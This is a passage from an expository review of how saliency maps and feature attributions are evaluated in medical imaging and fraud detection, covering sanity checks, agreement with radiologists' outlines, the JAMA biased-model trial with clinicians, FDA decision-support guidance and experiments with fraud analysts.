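The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more steps. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture shows up in the map. A user whose display omits the signs could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

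In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stay the same, they cannot have reflected the link between scan and diagnosis.

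Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance for a network with a single filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter responses are switched on. That pattern is constant in flat areas and changes at edges. A chest X-ray is full of edges, such as the ribs and the border of the heart, so a map could trace the anatomy accurately without reflecting anything the network learned.

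These results make an earlier experiment harder to interpret. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people pick the better of two networks that made the same predictions. If the method's maps hardly depend on the learned weights, it is unclear what people were responding to. They may have been responding to differences in the networks' architecture, which Adebayo and colleagues note can shape a map even before a network is trained.

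A method's result also depends on the test images and on how the tester compares the maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and trained one network to name the first and another to name the second. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and, like the plain gradient, passed the modified test. It may have seemed so insensitive before because a map has little else to highlight in a picture with one object. Conversely, on one of the original study's measures, which compares the visual structure of two images, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

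The test is still worth running, because a map that doesn't depend on a model's weights is useless for checking that model. But a map can pass the test and still have the red patch in the wrong place, because passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues tested whether heat maps highlight the correct location. They trained networks to detect ten findings on chest X-rays and applied seven heat map methods to a test set of 668 images. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how well people agree. The researchers measured overlap as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also recorded a hit whenever a map's hottest pixel, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline.

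Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29 per cent lower than the radiologists', and 66 per cent lower for lung lesions. It beat the radiologists on overlap for two of the ten findings. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

The researchers suspect that low resolution is part of the problem. A Grad-CAM grid may have 14 × 14 cells, which the program stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. On a chest film 35 centimetres across, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide, wider than many lung nodules. The smooth edges of the coloured patch come from the stretching and do not show where the model's evidence ended.

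The network scored 0.969 at identifying which images contained support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the hottest pixel in the Grad-CAM heat map was on a device in only 36 per cent of cases. The network may have learned to recognise patients with devices by something else in the image, or it may have detected the devices themselves and Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place.

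Saporta and colleagues argue that poor agreement between heat maps and experts cannot show whether the network relied on the wrong regions, the heat map misrepresented what the network used, or both. The radiologists marked where the disease was, not what the network used, so agreement measures localisation and plausibility rather than fidelity. Good agreement is also ambiguous, because a method that always coloured the lungs would score reasonably well on many lung diseases, even if the network relied on a label in the corner of the image.

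The main comparison also included only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding. Leaving out false alarms is reasonable, because they contain no disease to outline, but they are the cases in which a radiologist most needs help noticing an error. The researchers found that maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, and they suggest that maps may be safer to use in those cases. But the correlation was only 0.285 across all findings, which is too weak to rely on for an individual scan.

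### Removing what the map highlights

Testing a heat map's fidelity requires changing the image or the model and observing the effect. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test in which researchers kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked highest, gradually kept more, and measured how well the network maintained its score. A version of Integrated Gradients did best, with 0.735. Grad-CAM got 0.594, lower than the 0.683 from choosing parts at random.

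The researchers found Grad-CAM's maps more focused and easier to interpret than those of the methods that outscored it. The scores also conflicted with a second test, which measured the network's accuracy on partly revealed images, so the researchers recommend caution with the measure. Their caution is reasonable, because an X-ray with most of its content missing is unlike any image the network was trained on, and pixels scattered at random may preserve more of the overall picture than one solid patch. Even so, a vendor that chose Grad-CAM for the appearance of its maps would have picked a method that did worse than random selection on the first test.

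Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, proposed a more complete evaluation in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025). They assess a map's consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order, and report the results on a scorecard. They tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place.

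They compared two relatives of Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures how much the output changes. Eigen-CAM finds the dominant pattern across the feature maps without measuring how much that pattern affects the output. Ablation-CAM matched the lesions much better and also did better on fidelity. Covering the area that Eigen-CAM marked as most important barely reduced the model's accuracy. Both methods' maps changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the simulated X-ray dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy remained stable.

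One part of Lago and colleagues' fidelity assessment is questionable. In two cases, covering the hottest area of the heat map left the prediction unchanged, yet they rate one case as having higher fidelity because its map changed a lot. If the prediction stayed the same, it did not depend on the covered area, regardless of how much the map changed.

The order of the criteria is a bigger problem. In Lago and colleagues' framework, a map must pass the plausibility test before anyone assesses its fidelity. They describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information printed in the background of a scan. An accurate map of this classifier would have high fidelity but low plausibility, so a developer could discard the method that had exposed the flaw. It would be safer to test fidelity first and treat an implausible but faithful map as a warning about the model.

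### Plausible maps from models that use shortcuts

The flawed classifier is a case of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. Developers who see such a shortcut on a heat map may be tempted to train the model until its maps look right. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tests whether this removes the shortcut or only hides it.

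The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner, to represent the markers found on some images of skin lesions. In the strongest version, the square's colour matched the type of clothing in 95 per cent of training images. They penalised networks during training if their heat maps highlighted anything except the clothing, and measured the effect on new images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the type of clothing.

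The penalties mainly changed the maps. They increased the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that contained only the clothing, which changed the evidence available to the network, worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points.

In one case, a combination of these techniques did reduce the network's reliance on the square, and its maps shifted towards the clothing. But the maps' measured fidelity fell with every explanation method. The researchers interpret this to mean that the maps changed more than the network did. Before this training, a map could be accurate because it highlighted the square.

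These were small pictures of clothes, so the figures will not carry over to hospital scans. But with scans too, once developers use a model's heat maps as a training target, good-looking maps are no longer independent evidence that the model is sound. A hospital should ask the vendor how accurate the model is on images without the suspected shortcut.

### Regions with a stated level of fidelity

Most heat maps give no indication of how far to trust them. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set an error rate for new ones. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, and receives a region of the image that should be enough for the model to give the same answer.

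The method needs a set of calibration images but no expert outlines. For each calibration image, a program computes an ordinary attribution, which scores the parts of the image. It then finds the highest cut-off at which the model still gives its original answer when only the parts scoring above the cut-off are kept and the rest are set to a neutral value. Finally, it chooses a common cut-off low enough to preserve the answer for about 95 per cent of the calibration images, and applies it to each new image.

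With a poor attribution method, the program has to keep large areas to reach the chosen level, and with random scores it might keep the whole image. A smaller region therefore indicates a more informative attribution. In tests on six image datasets, a fast approximation of SHAP generally gave the smallest regions. Keeping whole patches of similar pixels worked better than selecting individual pixels, which produced scattered fragments.

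The guarantee depends on new images resembling the calibration images, so a hospital that buys a new scanner would have to calibrate again. It is also an average over all images, so at 95 per cent the method could fail for most patients with a rare disease and still meet the guarantee. The theorem limits only the chance of leaving out something needed for the prediction. A network's prediction can change when more of an image is restored, so keeping extra parts does not always preserve it. In the experiments, measured fidelity matched the chosen level more closely for patches than for single pixels.

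For a radiologist, the main limitation is that the method guarantees only that a region is enough to reproduce the model's answer. The region for "pneumonia" may contain diseased lung or a label, and other regions might have been enough too. The method makes the claim about location more precise, but it doesn't show what in the region led to the answer.

### Can a heat map justify trust in one scan?

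*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations of this kind cannot justify trust in an individual decision. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them, so they rely on unsupported intuition.

If a heat map places a red patch over the lower lung and a radiologist sees cloudiness there, she will probably assume that the model responded to the cloudiness, but the map does not show that it did. If she sees nothing there, the model may have detected something too subtle for her to see, or it may be wrong, and she cannot tell which from the map. In both cases she has to read the scan herself, as she would have without the map.

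Cinà and colleagues accept that this is a risk for images. They think the argument is weaker for health records, where a highlighted glucose level or body mass index has a clear meaning that a clinician can assess. They also point out that doctors already combine imperfect evidence, such as a CT scan that suggests an infection and a blood test that does not. But doctors have some idea how often a blood test is wrong, whereas few heat maps come with an error rate. A conformal guarantee would supply one only for location.

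Their stronger reply is that explanations help people find faults in a model. In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, heat maps of a network trained to detect pneumonia sometimes highlighted the disease, but often gave large values to features outside the lungs. These included the word PORTABLE, printed in a corner of some X-rays, and the markers for the patient's left side, which differed between scanners. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, so the word is a real clue that someone may be seriously ill. But it doesn't show what is in their lungs, and a network that relies on it could make mistakes at a hospital that uses portable machines differently.

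This use of a map avoids the problem that Ghassemi and colleagues identify. A highlighted patch over the lung could have a good or a bad cause, but there is no good medical reason for a pneumonia score to depend on a printed word, so the location alone is reason for suspicion. An engineer can then cover the word, run the network again and see whether the score falls. This test shows whether the score depends on the word, even if the map was unreliable.

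Ghassemi supports this kind of use. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on one of her talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. So the disagreement is mainly about what to show a clinician beside a single scan. Cinà and colleagues want clinicians to see explanations partly so that they can report odd ones. This could work when a heat map highlights a label, but the hospital would need to collect the reports, because one radiologist may dismiss a single strange map as a glitch.

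A model can still rely on the wrong features when its heat map shows no strange patches. For example, a network might rely on the overall contrast that one scanner produces, which affects the whole image, so no patch would look out of place. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, notes that people often use post-hoc explanations to restore confidence after a model has performed unevenly across hospitals or patient groups. Heat maps are poorly suited to that purpose. If a model has failed at another hospital, the people responsible for it need to retest it on that hospital's scans, even if the maps look reassuring.

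## Clinicians advised by a model that is sometimes wrong

When a heat map highlights the word PORTABLE, an engineer can cover the word and run the network again. A clinician usually can't, so the map helps her only if she notices that something is wrong and gives the model's advice less weight. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians do this. Some of the heat maps came from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased.

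### Biased advice about patients with respiratory failure

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who answered an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, each clinician read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each responsible.

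Two vignettes came without a model's prediction to establish a baseline, six came with predictions, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three vignettes in each series used biased predictions, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

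One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heat maps, for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlights the bones, whose density is a clue to age, rather than the lungs.

Clinicians got 73 per cent of the baseline diagnoses right. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level, in percentage points.

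| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not undo the harm from the biased models. They reduced the loss by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Without heat maps, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. The maps did little to correct this.

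The harm from biased advice was also much larger than the benefit from good advice. If these effects held in a hospital, clinicians who saw only predictions would do worse with the model than without it once its advice was biased for about a fifth of patients. For clinicians who also saw heat maps, that threshold would be about a third. That improvement would be useful, but it depends on small differences between the two groups that may be due to chance.

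### Why clinicians might overlook the highlighted bones

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team chose explanations they considered obvious, in which the model focused entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. The team expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. In the University of Michigan account, she says the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

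Every clinician in the trial would have known that pneumonia does not occur in the collarbone. But to reject a prediction because the heatmap highlighted the collarbone, a clinician also had to assume that the highlighted area was the evidence behind the score, and conclude that the model was wrong rather than the heatmap. Doubting the heatmap instead would have been reasonable, since even the best method in Saporta and colleagues' tests often put its hottest point outside the diseased area.

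The map also didn't show the most useful fact, that the model was responding to age. To work that out from a picture, a clinician would have to connect the bones to bone density, connect bone density to age, and then suspect that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people. An imaging specialist might do better than the hospital generalists in this trial. The researchers acknowledge the generalists' limited familiarity with such explanations as a possible limitation.

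An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered a system's advice on a shift plan. Participants welcomed the explanations but spent less time looking at the plan, and neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly. The researchers suspect that reading the explanation replaced independent checking. A clinician who spends a few seconds studying a heat map instead of the lungs may be no better informed.

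An explanation that prompts the reader to look at the image again could have the opposite effect. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports this effect among people deciding whether X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The model's advice was correct on 18 images and wrong on six. The wrong advice always appeared with the same six images, so people's responses to it may partly reflect how hard those images were to read.

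### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Many studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who receive both a prediction and an explanation, so an improvement may come entirely from the prediction. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* also rated only eight of the studies it included, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

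One of those eight studies separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 points of the six-point gain, so comparing only the first and last figures would have wrongly credited the whole gain to explainable AI.

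*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used the same three stages with nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor. At each stage, the participants looked at 65 ultrasound images and estimated how far the pregnancy had advanced. The explanations matched parts of the scan with parts of scans from the model's training data. This made them more informative than an ordinary heat map, because a clinician could see which earlier fetus the model treated as similar.

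The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and to 14.3 with the explanations, but the difference between the last two was again not significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better, on average, by copying it. Even with explanations, they ignored a better estimate more often than they followed a worse one.

Individuals reacted very differently to the explanations. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations to 98 per cent afterwards, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, and some of the others got worse. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

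With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The explanations also always came last, so practice may have contributed to the small improvement. The task was artificial, since the participants had no training in judging the length of a pregnancy by eye. Even so, the individual results should concern a hospital that plans to give all its staff the same display, because it could make some of them perform worse even if the average improves.

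Information about the model as a whole may help as much as an explanation of the individual case. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received a model's advice with either its performance figures, the contributions of individual features, or similar examples. Each group detected 60 to 62 per cent of infections, compared with 10 per cent when participants used a standard clinical rule.

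### Reasons for an insulin dose

Measurements in a patient's record are easier to interpret than patches of colour, so explanations based on them might be more useful. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai deployed the system in December 2022. Clinicians see the patient's recent blood glucose, medication and test results beside the recommended dose, and can click to see the ten factors the explanation ranks highest.

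The explanations use a variant of the Shapley value that also gives credit to pairs of features. For the toy lender's score of 3AB + C, it would assign 3 points to A and B as a pair, nothing to either alone, and 1 to C. This is better than splitting the 3 points between A and B, because the reader learns that the two matter only in combination. Doctors often have to think about insulin this way, since the right response to a glucose reading can depend on the dose before it.

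He and colleagues then had three specialists review the explanations, and turned their objections into constraints based on clinical guidelines. In simplified form, the program chooses the explanation's coefficients α to minimise

$$L_{\text{fit}}(\alpha)+\sum_k \lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha)$$

The first term measures how badly the explanation reproduces the model's doses on altered versions of the case. Each *C* penalizes the explanation for conflicting with a piece of medical knowledge, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team revised the constraints until the specialists agreed that the explanations matched medical common sense.

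These penalties apply to the explanation, not to the model that recommends the dose. If the model raises a dose for a medically absurd reason, the penalties push the explanation towards a sensible one. The team's "correctness rate" would not reveal this, because the specialists judged whether each factor, its direction and its size made medical sense, not whether the model had used it. The penalties may usefully remove errors introduced by the explanation method, but they could also hide the model's bad reasons, which a clinician needs to see when checking a doubtful dose.

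With the system's help, junior clinicians chose significantly more accurate doses, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. Both groups reported more confidence. He and colleagues measured the quality of decisions as well as whether clinicians accepted the advice. The system provides a dose as well as reasons, so the gain is evidence for the explanations only if it is measured against clinicians who see the same dose without them. The senior clinicians' results show that confidence can grow with little change in accuracy.

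How often clinicians accepted advice would have been a much weaker measure, because clinicians who accept more advice also accept more bad advice unless they become more selective. Clinicians' opinions of an explanation also do not reliably indicate how much it influences them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors prescribing for sepsis rated the usefulness of explanations at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the model.

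### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Some experiments find that explanations improve decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes one in which researchers varied whether a decision-support system's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than those who did not. The experiment measures something close to what a hospital needs to know, since it counts both.

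The same review lists this experiment among three it links to over-reliance or related biases. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations raise clinicians' acceptance of its correct advice from 70 to 80 per cent and of its incorrect advice from 40 to 50 per cent. Clinicians would then respond correctly in 74 cases instead of 68, but would accept two more mistakes. Whether this is better overall depends on how the mistakes affect patients, so a trial should report the two acceptance rates separately. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a similar combination of effects in physicians advised by a language model.

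The effect of explanations depends partly on the user's expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions, in which explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the model uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of X-rays in which explanations helped people who were not specialists in the task but did not significantly help specialists. They also cite a study of choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

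Less experienced staff have the most to gain from a correct explanation, and the junior doctors prescribing insulin may have benefited in this way. But less experienced staff are also less able to recognise a bad explanation. A hospital that wants to use explanations to support junior staff should therefore test the explanations with junior staff and include cases in which the model is wrong.

Another approach is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians do not have to detect the errors themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from following bad advice but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. Withholding a prediction can evidently influence a decision too. The approach is also weaker for a biased model, which may be confident in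 exactly the cases it gets wrong.

### From vignettes to patients

A vignette study lets researchers show the same patients to hundreds of clinicians and control when the model is wrong, which no hospital could ethically do with real patients. But the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial could not order another test, examine the patient again or see how the patient responded to treatment. They also did not have weeks to notice that the model kept predicting pneumonia in people over 80. The harm might therefore be smaller in real practice, though it could also be larger, because a tired doctor with a full ward may examine a heat map less carefully than a volunteer answering a survey.

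The trial also used biased predictions in half of the model-assisted vignettes, a far larger share than hospital staff would hope to see. Clinicians who see a bad prediction once a month may be less alert to it than those who see three in a short survey. The trial is good evidence that obvious heat maps do not reliably protect people from bad advice, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many diagnoses a particular system would change.

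Better judgements may not lead to different treatment either. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues report another randomised vignette study, in which a model's predictions improved clinicians' estimates of how long patients would live but did not change key decisions about referral to palliative care or planning for the end of life. They did not test explanations, though they propose adding them. If accurate predictions don't change a decision, a chart explaining those predictions seems unlikely to change it.

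Trials in live care can measure such effects directly. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes the protocol for a trial, at several hospitals, of a system that warns staff when a patient is at risk of cardiac arrest. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of patients or wards switch to the new system at different times, in random order. Researchers can then compare care before and after the switch while allowing for changes over time.

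The protocol favours "actionability" over explanations such as SHAP, which it says clinicians in acute care often find unhelpful. The researchers plan to measure how quickly an alert leads to steps such as a critical care consultation or stronger antibiotics, and to give staff practical guidance on responding. This is a reasonable priority when a patient may be about to collapse. But nurses also need some way to recognise false alerts, because acting on those faster is not a benefit. To find out whether explanations help nurses recognise them, a trial would have to give some wards alerts with explanations and others the same alerts without them.

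### The US condition of independent review

US law gives software developers a reason to care whether clinicians can check a recommendation. Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain the four conditions. The software must:

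- not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain signals and patterns such as a heart trace
- display, analyse or print medical information
- support or provide recommendations to a health care professional
- enable the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The X-ray models in Jabbour and colleagues' trial would fail the first condition, however good their heat maps were. The trial is still relevant to the fourth condition, because it tested whether clinicians who can see some of the basis for a model's decisions stop relying on the model when that basis is poor.

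The FDA's current guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, recommends that developers state the software's purpose, users and inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated it. It also recommends showing the clinician relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. The FDA also considers it helpful to show how the software applied its logic to that patient, but does not require a SHAP chart or any other attribution. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may satisfy the condition in another way.

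This is a broader and probably better idea of an explanation than a ranking of features. The guidance calls for validation results detailed enough for a clinician to spot groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. A warning that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 would have been far more useful to Jabbour and colleagues' participants than a picture of highlighted bones. Such a warning is possible only if the developer has found the problem, which clinicians seeing one patient at a time can't be expected to do.

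The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis or a stroke therefore remains a device, as does software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for some software that predicts longer-term risk. Urgency used to count under the third condition as well, but under the 2026 guidance it counts only under the fourth.

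The guidance takes the view that people over-rely on automation more when they must act urgently, and cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support. The concern is plausible in a hospital too. But biased predictions also misled participants in the Michigan trial, who were answering a survey with no patient in front of them, so keeping urgent software under the device rules deals with only part of the problem.

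The FDA is still working out its approach to devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

The guidance on decision-support software says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that clinicians can review a recommendation independently. Developers should include recommendations they know to be wrong, because a clinician who agreed with everything would get a perfect score on a test that used only correct ones. They should then count how often clinicians reject the wrong ones with and without the explanation.

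## Fraud analysts working with a deployed model

Researchers can test fraud analysts on real past orders, because a retailer eventually learns which orders were fraudulent. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, took part in two linked experiments of this kind. Both used the same three professional analysts and the model a large online retailer was running at the time.

The model, a random forest of many decision trees, gives each order a score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score below 500, about 82 per cent of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3 per cent. Analysts review the orders in between. The experiments therefore concern orders that the model could not classify with confidence.

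### Adding the score, then the explanation

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts were given 1,300 orders, half of them fraudulent, to approve or decline. At first they saw only the details of each order, such as the shipping address and the billing email. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and in the last stage they also saw an explanation. The explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions to the score, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away.

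The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, all in the same format. TreeInterpreter works only on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions about their features. It starts from the tree's average output, follows the order's path through the questions, and assigns each feature the change in the average that results from questions about that feature. The starting average and the contributions add up to the prediction, according to the tool's PyPI page.

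Suppose a tree gives an order an 80 per cent risk of fraud if it has both a new card and a foreign address, and no risk otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average risk is 20 per cent. For an order with both, a tree that splits on the card first moves from 20 to 40 per cent, then to 80 after splitting on the address. TreeInterpreter therefore gives the card 20 points and the address 40, although neither raises the risk without the other. A tree that splits on the address first makes identical predictions, but TreeInterpreter then gives the address 20 points and the card 40.

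Shapley values would give each feature 30 points. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows that TreeInterpreter's method tends to give too little credit to features near the top of a tree, because it follows a single order of features while SHAP averages over all possible orders. The difference shrinks in a large forest of varied trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives an example in which a cough affects one model more than another but gets less credit in that model.

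The analysts' results were as follows.

| Information shown | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
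| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

Whether the explanations look useful depends on which group of analysts is used for comparison. Analysts with explanations were 9 to 16 seconds faster than analysts with order details alone, but less accurate. They were 6 to 9 percentage points more accurate than analysts who had the score but no explanations, but hardly any faster. A vendor could truthfully advertise the speed gain from the first comparison and the accuracy gain from the second.

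Only the comparison with the score alone isolates the effect of the explanations, and neither difference in that comparison was statistically significant. With only the score, analysts were barely more accurate than a coin toss, so any improvement started from a very low level.

The analysts were least convinced that LIME helped them decide faster. Its explanations used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90 per cent of them. Explanations that hardly change from order to order give an analyst little help in telling the orders apart.

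### A design closer to the job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) changed several parts of this design in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. For each condition, they used 500 orders that the analysts had not seen before, and they kept the share of fraud at its real level of 15 per cent. They also let analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers counted an escalated order as correctly decided but added ten minutes to its decision time.

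The share of fraudulent orders can change which condition appears most accurate. If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates on orders with 15 per cent fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77 per cent with order details alone and 80 per cent with LIME. Order details alone would have dropped from first place to fourth. The analysts might also have behaved differently, because people who expect mostly honest customers are likely to miss more fraud when half the orders are fraudulent.

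Accuracy also treats a missed fraud and a lost sale as equally serious, and a $10 order as no less important than a $1,000 one. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{good orders declined}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{frauds approved}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{all good orders}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

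Here *v* is the value of an order, and λ, the value of the customer's future business, is set at three times *v*. The researchers assumed that declining a good order has a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale (β) and a 10 per cent chance of losing the customer (δ), so declining a good $100 order costs $80 on average. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because they set α at 3 to cover the lost goods, fees, possible penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud.

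The researchers also added two controls. In one, the explanation listed six features chosen at random from the full set. In the other, it listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4, and coloured them red or green at random.

| Information shown | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders declined | Escalated | Average time |
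|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | **8.9%** | 82.2% | **49.3%** | 12.0% | 2.2% | **51.3 s** |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | **83.2%** | 38.7% | **8.0%** | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
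| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy and the worst dollar regret, because they declined fewer good orders but missed more fraud. Approving every order would have been about 85 per cent accurate, better than any result in the table, but if all orders had the same value, the regret would have been about 13 per cent, also worse than any result there.

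None of the explanations significantly changed the analysts' dollar regret or accuracy compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds per order. The researchers repeated the regret calculation with a range of other costs and still found no significant differences.

Amarasinghe and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call this conclusion drastically different from the first experiment's. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues write that they attributed a significant gain to the explanations. The effect of the score changed more clearly, from lowering accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment to raising it by almost 6 in the second. Because the researchers changed several things at once, they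 cannot tell how much each change contributed.

### Explanations with no useful content

Analysts who saw random features or irrelevant facts did about as well as those who saw real explanations. These controls could have shown whether an improvement came from the content of the explanations or only from having something extra to read, but the real explanations did not improve decisions.

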